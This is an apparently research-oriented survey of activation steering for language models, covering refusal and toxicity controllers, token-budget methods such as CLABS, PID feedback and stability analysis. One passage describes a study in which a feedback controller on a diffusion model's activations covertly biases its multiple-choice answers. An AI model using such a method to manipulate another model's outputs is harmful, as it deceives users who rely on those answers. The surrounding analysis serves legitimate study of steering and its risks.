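Karnik and Bansal tested BRT-Align and RE-Control on prompts that led to offensive answers without steering. The recursive version of BRT-Align made 54% to 85% of the answers inoffensive, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 48% for RE-Control. They trained the RE-Control networks themselves and moved the method from the last layer to layer 20, where it detected offensive text somewhat better, so Kong and colleagues' own version might do better or worse.

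The same classifier also defined the training labels and scored the results, so any text it classifies as inoffensive scores well. One of the paper's examples of a successful correction includes a question about how the reader would feel in the shoes of "a 5000mm snowstorm". On the steered prompts, BRT-Align's answers were usually less similar in meaning to the prompt than RE-Control's.

### Switching a fixed vector on

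Conditional activation steering uses the measurement only to decide whether to steer. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) compute one vector that represents a type of prompt and another that makes the model refuse. If the cosine similarity between the activation and its projection onto the first vector passes a threshold, the method adds the second vector at a fixed strength.

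A search over training prompts determines the layer, the threshold, and whether the similarity must be above or below that threshold. For Hermes 2 Pro, the search gave layer 7 and a similarity below 0.048. The search has to try both options, above and below, partly because this similarity ignores sign. For example, with a condition vector of (1, 0), the activations (3, 4) and (−3, 4) both have a similarity of 0.6.

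Lee and colleagues tested 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts.

| Refusals (%) | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, before | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Adding the refusal vector without the condition also made the models refuse harmless prompts. This is clearer evidence for live measurement than the comparison in *LiSeCo*, because the refusal vector is the same with and without the condition.

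According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a later paper that re-ran the method with its official code, the check takes place only while the model processes the prompt, so the controller never measures the effect of its own correction. This makes it feedforward control rather than feedback in the stricter sense. A separate classifier that reads the prompt could operate the same switch, but that would require running another model.

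Other methods use a different condition for intervening, a different correction, or both. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) separates the decision of when to steer from the steering method, so that it can be combined with any steering method or trained together with it. In the paper's experiments, this gave a better balance between reducing toxicity and preserving the model's abilities than conditional activation steering did.

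*Steering When Necessary* (2025) uses classifiers on selected attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens, to decide whether to steer and how strongly. When it detects a deviation, it also backtracks and generates the text again. This lets it remove words the model has already written, whereas the other methods in this section can change only what comes next. However, the model has to generate that part of the text twice.

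*BarrierSteer* (2026) cites ODESteer, an ICLR 2026 method that describes steering with an ordinary differential equation. The equation gives a direction of movement at every point, so the activation can follow a curved path, whereas LiSeCo moves it in one straight step.

### False triggers, missed cases and the edge

A limit avoids needless corrections only to the extent that its trigger is accurate. Karnik and Bansal measured how often each value function misclassified Llama2-7b's answers. They also tested SAP (Chen et al., 2025), which encloses the permitted region with many flat boundaries instead of one.

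| Trigger | Unsafe answers missed | Safe answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BRT-Align, recursive version | 1.5% | 25% |
| BRT-Align, final margin only | 4.0% | 16% |
| RE-Control | about 100% | 0% |
| SAP | 0% | 99.5% |

In theory, a value of zero or less means that an offensive passage is inevitable, but the learned estimate fell that low on a quarter of the safe answers.

False triggers can outnumber correct ones because most answers are safe. On BeaverTails, a set of safety-test prompts, the classifier rated 14% of Llama2-7b's unsteered answers as unsafe. If the error rates in the table hold there, then out of every thousand answers, the recursive version would flag 139 of the 141 unsafe ones and about 215 safe ones. A version trained on the final margin would flag about 138 safe answers, but would miss about four more unsafe ones.

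Lee and colleagues' refusal rates don't measure how often the condition missed harmful prompts or triggered falsely. After steering, 9% to 17% of harmful prompts still received no refusal, either because the condition missed them or because the refusal vector was too weak. Some refusals would have happened without steering. Cheng and Amo Alonso report only the overall accuracy of their probes, which doesn't separate missed cases from false triggers.

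The effect of a false trigger depends on the correction it causes. In LiSeCo and activation capping, the correction is proportional to the distance past the limit. In the example with w = (3, 4) and a limit of 5, a score of 5.1 leads to a correction of length 0.02, so a probe error near the limit changes the activation very little. In control terms, the gain is zero inside the region and one outside, so the correction grows continuously from zero.

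Conditional activation steering adds the whole refusal vector only when the similarity passes a threshold, so the model can answer one question and refuse a nearly identical one. BRT-Align has the same problem, since a tiny change in V can switch the correction from nothing to a change of length up to R. Karnik and Bansal suggest filters that blend the correction in gradually. This makes the transition less abrupt, but it also means correcting some activations that are still inside the permitted region, or applying a weaker correction to those that have just left it.

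## Deciding from token to token when to steer

A limit on how far an activation may stray does not determine how many tokens the controller will steer. Because steering every token reduces fluency, one can instead fix the share of tokens that the controller may steer, called the intervention budget, and use measurements to choose which ones. With a budget of 20%, the controller adds the steering vector at one token in five on average.

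Such a controller updates at each token, so it can adjust the steering throughout the answer instead of across a few dozen layers.

### How steering carries over to later tokens

In every layer, attention computes two vectors for each token, a key and a value. The key influences how strongly later tokens attend to this token, and the value is the information they receive from it. As *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes, models store past keys and values in a cache and use them to process every later token. Steering a token at layer 16 changes its keys and values in the layers above, and the changed versions stay in the cache for the rest of the text.

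*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) argues that the effects of activation steering can build up over layers and tokens, which makes it unstable and sensitive to its settings. The paper instead proposes changing the cached keys and values once, after the model has read the prompt.

A controller that reads and steers at a single layer can't measure this build-up directly. Its reading depends only on the layers below the point where the steering enters, and steering doesn't change the keys and values those layers cache for a given text. Past steering can therefore change the next reading only by changing which words the model writes, however much steering the cache holds in higher layers.

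Feedback reaches the sensor only through each new token. The token is also the main disturbance, because its meaning shifts the sensor's reading and because the model samples it at random.

The effect of steering can last long after the steering stops. In the music study, *Closing the Loop*, a controller lowered the pitch of pieces that had started high, then switched off. In the middle of these pieces, the average pitch was about 35 semitones below that of unsteered pieces. In the last part, with the steering off, it was still 22 semitones below. The cached activations could explain this, but so could the low notes, since the model continues the music it has already produced.

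### Spending the budget at random

The simplest way to limit steering to a share of the tokens is to decide at random whether to steer each one, which Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) tested in *A Coin Flip Per Token*. With Llama 3.1 8B, steering a random half of the tokens gave over 95% of the toxicity reduction that came from steering all of them. For fear and sadness, steering 70% of the tokens gave over 75% of the full effect. In Gemma 2 2B, perplexity and repetition rose with the share of steered tokens.

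Choosing which tokens to steer by coin flip is open loop, because the choice doesn't depend on the activations. It still achieves 95% of the effect of steering every token, so a feedback controller that picks its tokens carefully can improve on it only slightly unless it does better than steering every token.

Eshraghi and colleagues also found that the best steering strength rises as the budget falls. When more unsteered tokens separate the steered ones, steering can be stronger at each steered token before the quality of the text drops.

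### Steering the tokens that are furthest behind

In their later comparison, *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi and colleagues introduced two rules that choose which tokens to steer based on each token's signal, which is the projection of its activation onto a direction built from sparse autoencoder features. They orient the signal so that a higher value always means more of the wanted behaviour.

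Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP) steers a token if its signal is at or below a threshold, so raising the threshold makes CFP steer more tokens. CFP evaluates each token separately and keeps no record of earlier ones.

Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering, or CLABS, adds a short memory. A Bernoulli draw is a coin flip with an adjustable probability, and CLABS computes a new probability for every token:

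1. Standardise the signal with the calibration mean and standard deviation to get ŝ(t).
2. Compute the error e(t) = s* − ŝ(t), with a target value s* of 0.75.
3. Update a running average of the errors: ē(t) = 0.8 · ē(t−1) + 0.2 · e(t), starting from zero.
4. Compute the steering probability p(t) = p₀ + 1.0 · e(t) + 0.2 · ē(t), and keep it between 0 and 1.
5. Steer the token with this probability, always at the same strength.

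The average is called leaky because old errors fade from it. With these settings, it covers roughly the last five tokens. The starting level p₀ controls the share of tokens that CLABS steers. Eshraghi and colleagues adjusted p₀ on separate calibration texts until that share matched the budget.

Suppose the calibration mean is 12, the standard deviation is 4 and p₀ is −0.4. Five invented projections then give:

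| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 16 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 12 |
| Standardised signal ŝ | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| Error e | −0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Leaky average ē | −0.05 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Steering probability p | 0 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.46 |

At token 1, the formula gives −0.66, so CLABS sets the probability to zero. At token 2, the average is 0.8 × (−0.05) + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.11, and the probability is −0.4 + 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.11 = 0.37. The five probabilities average 0.49, close to a 50% budget.

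Tokens 2 and 5 have the same signal, so CFP would treat them alike. With a threshold of 11.5, it would steer only tokens 3 and 4. CLABS is more likely to steer token 5 than token 2, because the tokens just before token 5 were also behind the target.

The memory has only a modest influence, however. If the error stays at e, the two error terms add up to 1.2 times e. If the error keeps the same size but changes sign at every token, their sum settles at about 1.02 times the current error. A lasting shortfall therefore raises the probability about 17% more than an error of the same size that alternates in sign.

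CLABS is also closer to a threshold rule than its coin flips suggest. With a gain of 1.0 on the present error, the probability of steering rises from 0 to 1 as the signal falls by one standard deviation. If the standardised signals follow a standard normal distribution, about 60% of tokens fall outside this range at a 50% budget. The probability for those tokens is either 0 or 1, so the decision is certain, as it is under CFP.

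### A target with little to do

When a controller has a fixed budget, its target value has little effect on when it steers. Suppose someone raises CLABS's target by 1. Every error rises by 1, and so does the leaky average once it has settled. Together, these increases add 1.2 to the sum in step 4. The controller would now steer too many tokens, so the calibration lowers p₀ by 1.2, which restores the old probabilities for all but the first few tokens of each answer.

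The budget, rather than the target, thus determines how much CLABS steers in total. CLABS gives more of this fixed amount to tokens and passages that are further behind, but it doesn't hold the signal at 0.75 the way cruise control holds a car at 65 miles per hour.

CLABS can also steer a larger share of the tokens in one text than in another, because the budget is an average over all texts. At a 50% budget, it might steer 70% of the tokens in an aggressive reply and 30% in a polite one. The coin-flip rule steers about half the tokens in both.

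### Does it matter which tokens the controller picks?

Eshraghi and colleagues compared the rules using the same steering vector, layer and strength, and calibrated each rule to the same budgets for the share of tokens steered. They steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B away from toxicity and towards fear or sadness, and averaged the results over three random seeds. Classifiers scored how far the text had moved from the unsteered version. On the test prompts, the share of tokens each rule steered stayed within 4 percentage points of its budget.

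The other rules were the coin flip, two rules based on next-token entropy, and one that steers the tokens that the sparse autoencoder reconstructs most accurately. CFP and CLABS changed behaviour more than any of these for both models and all three targets. At the smallest budgets, they had two to three times the effect of the coin flip, and led the entropy rules by about as much. The differences shrank as the budgets grew, because all the rules become identical when they steer every token. With a budget of about half the tokens, CLABS achieved 89% to 92% of the full effect on the two emotions.

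Live measurement is the most plausible cause of this advantage, because neither the vector nor the number of steered tokens can explain it. Two features of the design make the size of the advantage uncertain.

The experiments keep the steering strength fixed. Since the best strength rises as the budget falls, a strength that suits dense steering is probably too low at a 20% budget. A stronger push would help the coin flip, but it might help CFP and CLABS as much or more. The experiments don't compare the rules with each at its own best strength. They also don't test steering every token at half strength, which is a simpler alternative to a 50% budget.

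The other is a correction that follows every steering step. After adding the vector, Eshraghi and colleagues limit the activation's projection on the feature direction to between 0 and 40. For toxicity in Gemma, the direction points towards toxic text and the steering strength is −35. If we ignore a rescaling step before the limit, a token with a projection of 10 moves to −25, and the limit then raises it to 0. This in effect removes the toxic component, as directional ablation would. But a token that starts at −5 also ends at 0, so steering moves it slightly towards toxicity.

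If many tokens start below zero, some of the advantage of CFP and CLABS could come from not steering those tokens, and a plain fixed vector would not harm them in this way. The limit also means that no method in the comparison, including the one that steers every token, adds a purely fixed vector.

These tests provide less evidence on random disturbances, because Eshraghi and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model pick its most probable token nearly every time. With more random sampling, the signal might vary more from token to token, and a memory that averages over several tokens might be more useful.

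### The quality cost of steering every token

Eshraghi and colleagues also measured whether steered models still follow instructions. They used 200 instructions from AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary requests to an assistant. Two language models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each steered answer with the unsteered answer to the same request. A win rate above 50% means that the judge preferred the steered answers. For Gemma 2 2B, steered away from toxicity, the results were:

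| Tokens steered | Perplexity | Win rate, GPT-5-mini (%) | Win rate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | – | – |
| All | 41.2 | 43.2 | 44.9 |
| Half, by coin flip | 30.2 | 50.1 | 52.3 |
| Half, highest entropy | 28.1 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| Half, by CFP | 24.5 | 57.1 | 56.4 |
| Half, by CLABS | 23.9 | 56.2 | 55.6 |

Steering every token nearly doubled the perplexity. Steering only a random half of the tokens avoided about 60% of that increase, and CFP and CLABS avoided more than 90%. CLABS had lower perplexity than CFP. CFP had slightly higher win rates, but the difference was smaller than the reported uncertainty of about 2.5 points. The memory in CLABS therefore did not visibly improve instruction following.

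It is unclear why steering away from toxicity improves answers to harmless requests. Both models are base models with no training as assistants, so their unsteered answers may be easy to improve.

The budgets in this table may also differ in practice. The check on the actual share of steered tokens covers the toxicity and emotion prompts, not AlpacaEval. If Eshraghi and colleagues kept the thresholds from the toxicity prompts, CFP would steer fewer tokens in a polite answer about gardening, while the coin flip would still steer half the tokens. Part of the difference in perplexity would then come from steering less. Steering less is also a benefit of measuring, but it is different from picking the right tokens for a given budget.

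The results for fear suggest that this can't be the whole explanation. An ordinary answer contains little fear, so choosing tokens that lack it gives no reason to steer fewer of them. Even so, perplexity fell from 48.6 when every token was steered towards fear to 33.1 with the coin flip, 27.1 with CFP and 25.4 with CLABS, all at a 50% budget.

These fearful answers had low perplexity, but at a 50% budget both judges slightly preferred the unsteered answers. The win rates were about 47% for CFP and 45% to 46% for CLABS. The rule based on autoencoder reconstruction did as well as CFP, although it does not take fear into account. Prompting for fear gave win rates of 50% and 48%.

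### Separating measurement from memory

Unlike a coin flip, CLABS uses a measurement of the current token and a memory of recent ones. Eshraghi and colleagues separate the effects of the two in an appendix ablation that removes one term at a time. They tested Gemma 2 2B on toxic prompts with answers of up to 64 tokens, and recalibrated each version to a 50% budget.

| Version | Toxicity reduction | Perplexity |
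|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 8.4 ± 0.2 |
| Constant probability | 0.12 ± 0.02 | 9.8 ± 0.7 |
| Leaky average only | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 9.0 ± 0.5 |
| Present error only | 0.21 ± 0.02 | 8.9 ± 0.4 |
| Both terms (CLABS) | 0.24 ± 0.02 | 8.6 ± 0.2 |

Measuring the error at the current token raises the reduction from 0.12 to 0.21, and adding the memory raises it to 0.24. The current error therefore accounts for three quarters of the improvement over a constant probability. If the ± values are standard deviations over the three seeds, the first gain is about 5.5 standard errors and the second about 1.8, so there is strong evidence that measuring the error helps but only weak evidence that the memory adds to it.

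Using only the average over the preceding tokens to decide when to steer worked little better than deciding by coin flip. A plausible reason is that the average describes earlier tokens, while the vector acts on the current one.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier study, in which steering a random half of the tokens gave nearly the full toxicity reduction. In the ablation, it gave only half as much reduction as CLABS. The earlier figure comes from Llama, and the ablation from Gemma with shorter answers, so the value of measuring probably depends on the model. Choosing the tokens better can add little in a model where steering a random half already gives nearly the full reduction.

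The ablation also can't show whether CLABS does better because it picks the right tokens within each text or because it steers some texts more than others. A further test could separate these explanations by recording the share of tokens that CLABS steers in each text, then steering that text again with tokens chosen at random at the same rate. Eshraghi and colleagues don't report such a test, but a study of another kind of language model includes a close equivalent.

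### Feedback across denoising steps

Masked diffusion language models start with a row of blanks instead of writing from left to right. In each round, called a denoising step, the model predicts all the remaining blanks at once and keeps some of the predictions. It tries the others again in the next round, but never changes a token it has kept.

A controller that acts between denoising steps can read the same word repeatedly before that word is final. It can steer, measure how the probability of a given answer has changed, and adjust the strength. When a controller acts once per token, the reading after a correction belongs to a different word.

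In *Noise Out, Bias In*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) built such a controller to show that someone with access to a deployed model's activations could bias its answers. The controller measures the probability of one option in a multiple-choice question and sets the strength of a fixed steering vector from the present error and the sum of past errors. It keeps the strength between zero and an upper limit. When the formula gives a value outside this range, the controller stops adding to the sum, which engineers call anti-windup. Otherwise, the sum could keep growing and hold the strength at the limit long after the error had shrunk.

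The controller cannot change an answer after the model has committed to it. In the main experiment, the model committed one token per step for 32 steps, and the controller's later commands had no effect.

Hashmi and colleagues asked the model LLaDA-8B-Instruct 400 questions, each with its options in three different orders. The questions gave no basis for choosing between two of their options, so the right answer was to abstain. Each method's score was the share of answers that picked the target option minus the share that picked the other one.

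| Strength of the vector | Score (percentage points) | Invalid answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| One constant for all questions, equal to the controller's average | 3.5 | 20.8 |
| One constant for all questions, tuned | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| One constant per question, equal to the controller's average on it | 8.4 | 13.4 |
| Feedback | 16.7 | 7.8 |

The first, third and fourth steered rows use the same vector at the same average strength, so comparing them shows where the gain comes from. Giving each question its own constant strength adds 4.9 points to the score. Varying the strength within each answer adds another 8.3 points and reduces the number of invalid answers. Adding a derivative term did not help, and the score with it was 16.0.

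Hashmi and colleagues explain the advantage with a linear model in which each question needs a different steering strength to reach the target, so any fixed strength is too strong for some questions and too weak for others. This explains the gain from choosing a constant strength for each question, but the larger gain comes from adjusting the steering within an answer.

Some of that gain might not require live measurement. Because the error is largest at the start, the controller may steer strongly at first and more weakly later on many questions. One could record its average strength at each step and apply that schedule to every question. The tests include constant strengths but no such schedule.

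The effect also depended heavily on the order of the options. The score was 39.5 when the target option came first and averaged 5.3 when it was in the other two positions. In a second model, LLaDA-MoE, a tuned constant scored 25.6 and feedback scored 23.3, a small but statistically clear difference. In a third, Dream-7B, feedback scored 7.5 and the best fixed vector scored 6.7, a difference too small to show which is better. Hashmi and colleagues conclude that feedback helps when examples differ widely in the strength they need, and adds little when one strength suits them all.

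### Getting past a threshold in music

In the music study, the integral term solves a problem caused by the steering method. *Closing the Loop* steers through a sparse autoencoder that keeps only the 128 most active of its 4,096 features and sets the rest to zero. The method adds a steering vector, multiplied by λ, to the features, and the autoencoder then selects the top 128 again. If λ is below about 1, the added features are too weak to be selected, and the steering has no effect. A user who tries to raise the pitch gradually hears no change at first, then a sudden jump.

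The controller measures the average activity of the 32 features that matter most for the attribute and compares it with a target that rises over 64 steps. While the features stay at zero, the integral term, which sums past errors, grows and raises λ until they become active. With the proportional term alone, λ averaged 0.66, too low to pass the threshold reliably. Adding the integral term raised the average to 1.14, and adding a derivative term made almost no further difference.

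*Closing the Loop* reports 62% to 67% less intervention with its controller than with a fixed strength. The fixed strength in this comparison was λ = 3.0, which was more than the task needed. When steering toward higher pitch, the two methods reached almost the same average note. The controller's music scored slightly lower for quality loss (0.45 compared with 0.64), but the margins of error overlap.

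For longer notes, the paper also includes a fixed λ of 1.0, which is about the controller's own average. The fixed strength did better on both counts:

| | Average note length (ticks) | Quality loss |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 8.0 | 3.1 |
| Fixed strength, λ = 1.0 | 21.2 | 2.9 |
| Controller, average λ about 1.0 | 18.9 | 8.5 |

Updating λ less often did not help, so rapid changes did not cause the loss. According to the study, the loss comes from how the controller varies λ over the whole piece. Steering still starts more smoothly with the controller than with a constant λ. But this benefit of the integral term doesn't carry over to ordinary activation addition, which has no threshold to overcome because even a small multiple of the vector changes the activation.

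### Steering a robot by its measured height and speed

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce the movements of a robot arm, so a controller can measure the behaviour itself instead of a projection. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Babu, Kotevska and colleagues, 2026) used the arm's height or speed as the signal. The targets were twice the arm's starting height and a speed of 30 cm per second. At every time step, a PID controller computed a value between 0 and 20 from the error and set ten motion-related neurons to that value.

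The model OpenVLA completed 71.4% of tasks without steering across four sets of simulated tasks. Holding the neurons at a constant 20 reduced this to 27.4% for height and 1.8% for speed. With the PID controller, the success rates were 71% for height and 72.5% for speed.

Yet the controller barely changed the height and speed it was meant to control. Averaged over the four sets, the arm's mean height was 0.79 m with and without it. The mean speed was 14.3 cm per second with the controller and 14.2 without, less than half of the target. Steering with a constant of 5 did about as well, with a mean speed of 14.4 cm per second and a success rate of 71.6%. These results show that gentle steering preserves task performance, but not that feedback achieved the target height or speed.

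Babu and colleagues also trained a controller by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for both meeting the steering goal and completing the task. The controller raised the success rate to 73.9% in the height experiment and 76.1% in the speed experiment, again with almost no change in mean height or speed. Since they trained it separately on each task, it may simply have learned to make the robot better at that task.

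The PID controller had a clearer effect on a second benchmark, BridgeData V2. A measure of how high and how long the arm stayed raised increased from 39.2 without steering to 47.3, while task success rose from 40% to 46%. A constant of 20 produced a similar score on that measure, 48.0, but task success fell to 12.5%. The comparison did not include weaker constants, such as the 5 that preserved task success in the first experiment.

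## Setting the gains and checking stability

Badly chosen gains can make any of these controllers worse than a fixed vector. A controller that reacts too strongly to a shortfall pushes the signal past its target, then overcorrects for the excess, and the signal may keep swinging above and below the target. A fixed vector can't cause this because it doesn't change in response to the signal.

### Stability when every token adds noise

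A feedback loop on a language model's activations is stable if the expected error approaches a fixed value from any starting point and the variance of the error stays below a fixed limit. Stability is defined this way because every new token shifts the model's signal at random, so the signal never settles at one value as a car's speed does under a stable cruise control.

Eshraghi and colleagues prove both properties for CLABS, which computes a steering probability for each token. Their proof uses the one-line model from the first section, where φ is the share of the signal that carries over to the next token, β₀ is the prompt's level without steering, and g is the shift from steering one token.

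Nguyen and colleagues use a definition of stability that doesn't involve probabilities, called input-to-state stability. It requires the error at each layer to be no larger than the sum of two terms. One depends on the initial error and shrinks to zero with depth, and the other depends only on the largest disturbance.

Both definitions allow a large remaining error, so a loop that always settles 3 units from its target counts as stable. Open-loop steering is also stable in the one-line model. If a method steers every token with the same probability p, the average signal approaches β₀ + g·p/(1 − φ). Feedback therefore has no stability advantage over a fixed vector, and it can make a stable system unstable.

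### Conditions on the gains

CLABS carries two numbers from one token to the next, the present error and the leaky average of past errors. Without noise, a fixed linear rule turns each pair into the next. Such a rule usually has two modes, which are patterns that each step multiplies by a constant factor λ. A factor of 0.5 halves the pattern at every token, and a factor of −0.5 also reverses its sign. The factors can also be complex, which makes the error oscillate. The loop is stable if both factors have an absolute value below one.

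The factors solve an equation of the form λ² − Tλ + D = 0. A standard criterion, the Jury test, gives stability without solving it. Both factors have a size below one exactly when

1 − T + D > 0, 1 + T + D > 0 and |D| < 1.

For CLABS, let κp be the gain on the present error, κi the gain on the leaky average, and β the weight of the newest error in that average. With a = φ − gκp, the two coefficients are T = a + (1 − β) − βgκi and D = (1 − β)a. From the Jury test, Eshraghi and colleagues derive the region

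0 ≤ a < 1 and 0 ≤ gκi < (2 − β)(1 + a)/β.

The number a is the fraction of an error that remains after one token if only the proportional term acts. If a is negative, that term alone overshoots the target. Gains in the region are stable, but so are some gains outside it, because some negative values of a also pass the Jury test.

A controller that adds up past errors without forgetting any needs a different condition. Hashmi and colleagues model such a loop with a signal of which a share γ carries over at each step, and which rises by b per unit of steering strength. They state that the loop is stable for a range of gains. Applied to their model, the Jury test gives the exact range:

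|γ − bKp| < 1 and 0 < bKi < 2(1 + γ) − 2bKp.

For PID Steering, whose steps are layers, Nguyen and colleagues give the condition

q + Mh < 1.

Here q bounds the share of the error that remains after one layer's proportional correction, M bounds the size of the Jacobian, and h is the size of the integral gain. Because of the sign error in the proof, the condition needs a separate check.

The condition guarantees stability if every layer multiplies a single number by the same positive factor and the integral gain is positive. Because h measures only size, the condition also allows negative integral gains, which push the error away from zero. For example, if each layer passes the error on unchanged, Kp = 1 and Ki = −0.1 satisfy the condition, but the error eventually grows by about 9% per layer.

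The condition can also fail for positive gains when layers rotate activations. Suppose each activation is a vector of two numbers, and every layer rotates it by 90 degrees without changing its length. With Kp = 1 and Ki = 0.5, q is 0 and Mh is 0.5, but the error eventually grows by about 20% per layer because the stored sum keeps acting in the wrong direction. Limits on size alone therefore can't guarantee stability, although real layers are unlikely to rotate every activation this far, since each layer adds its output to the existing residual stream.

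Skifstad and colleagues' tracking bound doesn't fill this gap, because it doesn't cover the controller that A-LQR runs.

### Two prompts with different natural levels

The following example uses the CLABS model to show what a stable loop achieves. The settings are φ = 0.8, g = 0.5, κp = 0.4, κi = 1 and β = 0.2. The steering probability starts at p₀ = 0.2, and the target is 1. These settings give a = 0.6, and gκi is 0.5, far below the stability limit of 14.4.

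Eshraghi and colleagues derive the average error that remains after the loop has settled:

e = [(1 − φ)(s* − β₀) − g·p₀] / [1 − φ + g(κp + κi)].

Suppose prompt A has a natural level of 0 and prompt B a natural level of −1. The denominator is 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.9 for both. The remaining error is 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11 for prompt A and 0.3/0.9 ≈ 0.33 for prompt B. The controller reaches these errors by steering about 36% of the tokens for A and 67% for B.

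| | Error on prompt A | Error on prompt B | Gap between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Fixed steering rate of 0.356 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Fixed steering rate of 0.511 | −0.28 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

On prompt A, feedback leaves the same average error as steering at a fixed rate, when both apply the same amount of steering. It does better on prompt B because it measures the larger shortfall and steers more often.

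The rate of 0.511 is the average that feedback uses across both prompts, and it leaves the same average error as feedback, 0.22. As in the first section's example, feedback narrows the gap between prompts but doesn't bring their average closer to the target, because in a linear model the average signal depends only on the average amount of steering.

The same applies to the integral term. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that raising κi reduces the remaining error, but the proof keeps p₀ fixed, so the controller also steers more. In their experiments they adjust p₀ to the budget for every choice of gains, so, as they note, the result doesn't predict which method does best at a matched budget. In the example, raising κi to 10 while holding the average rate at 0.511 would give errors of 0.20 and 0.24, which almost closes the gap but leaves the average error at 0.22.

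Feedback narrows the gap more when g is larger. The gap under feedback is (1 − φ)/[1 − φ + g(κp + κi)] times the gap at a fixed rate. With φ = 0.8 and the gains Eshraghi and colleagues use (κp = 1.0 and κi = 0.2), this factor is 0.25 when g is 0.5. When g is 0.05, the factor is 0.77, so feedback narrows the gap only a little.

They do not report estimates of φ or g, so readers can't check whether their gains fall inside their own stability region. At these gains, being inside the region requires only that g is no larger than φ. With φ = 0.8, the linear loop would become unstable only if steering one token raised the next reading by almost 1.8 standard deviations. That seems unlikely, since steering affects the next reading only through the sampled word. The CLABS loop is more likely to be too weak to matter than to be unstable.

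### What happens when a gain is too high

Making the loop unstable takes a much larger integral gain. In the loop with a plain sum, if γ = 0.8, b = 0.5 and Kp = 0.4, then 0.6 of an error remains after the proportional correction. Stability then requires bKi < 3.2, so Ki must be below 6.4.

With Ki = 7, each step multiplies one mode by −0.4 and the other by −1.5. The first dies out, but the second grows. A deviation of 0.1 in the second mode becomes −0.15, then 0.225, then about −0.34, and exceeds 5 in size after ten steps. With Ki = 1, both factors have a size of about 0.77, so deviations die out and the error goes to zero.

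In practice, a limit on the steering strength stops the growth. If the strength is limited to between 0 and 1, the target is 1, and the signal starts at 0, the signal first overshoots to about 1.8. It then keeps swinging irregularly between about 0.8 and 1.2 as the controller repeatedly switches steering between zero and full strength. Because an unstable steering loop doesn't always drive the signal to extreme values, plotting the steering strength over time as well as the signal helps detect instability.

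The limit on κi in CLABS is much higher than the limit for a plain sum, mostly because the two gains are scaled differently. A leaky average gives each new error a weight of β, so with β = 0.2 a gain of 7 adds only 1.4 per unit of new error. Measured per unit of new error, the limit is 2.88 for the leaky average and 3.2 for the plain sum, so forgetting old errors does not by itself make a loop safer at high gains.

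### Integral windup

Forgetting does help against integral windup, in which a plain sum keeps growing while the command is at its upper limit.

Suppose a controller has only an integral term with a gain of 0.1, and its command can't exceed 1. After 50 tokens with an error of 1, the summed error is 50 and the formula gives a command of 5. If the error then changes to −1, the sum falls by 1 per token. The controller keeps steering at full strength for about 40 more tokens, although the signal is already above its target.

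A leaky average with β = 0.1 can't grow larger in magnitude than the largest error. After the same 50 tokens it is 0.995, and about 7 more tokens with an error of −1 change its sign. Reversing in 7 tokens rather than 40 matters when the answer is 128 tokens long.

The drawback of a leaky average is that it leaves an offset. Once the error has settled, the leaky average equals the error, so it can only contribute to the correction while some error remains. In the two-prompt example, a plain sum would remove both errors by steering 40% of the tokens for prompt A and 80% for prompt B. With a leaky average, even the largest κi in the stable region leaves errors of about 0.007 and 0.02.

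Freezing the sum at the limits, as Hashmi and colleagues do, avoids this trade-off. In the 50-token example, the sum would stop at 10, and the first error of −1 would lower the command to 0.9. The loop can still remove a steady-state error within its limits.

Windup is most likely when the target is out of reach. For a prompt with a natural level of −2, the example would need a steering probability of 1.2 to reach its target. Even steering every token leaves an error of 0.5, so unless the sum is frozen, it grows by 0.5 per token until the answer ends. Removing this error requires a stronger vector or a lower target, because no gain can raise a probability above 1.

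### Noise and the limits on steering

CLABS flips a coin to decide whether to steer each token, which adds noise to the loop. A flip with probability p has variance p(1 − p), at most 1/4, so it adds at most g²/4 to the noise variance, or 0.0625 when g = 0.5. The long-run variance of the error is at most c times the total noise variance, where c depends on the gains.

The table gives c for the two-prompt example with different integral gains. The last column gives κp + βκi, the immediate rise in the steering probability when the error rises by 1.

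| Integral gain κi | Error on A | Error on B | Noise multiplier c | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate of 0.356 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 25 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 8.2 | 5.4 |

Moderate feedback makes random deviations fade sooner, which steadies the signal within each prompt. It therefore helps somewhat even on prompt A, where the average error is the same as with a fixed rate. A gain of 25 is below the stability limit of 28.8, but it amplifies the noise about three times as much as open-loop steering does.

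The limits on the steering probability become a problem well before that. With κi = 10, a rise of about 0.4 in the error takes the probability from 0 to 1. The controller then works almost like a switch, and the linear analysis no longer applies.

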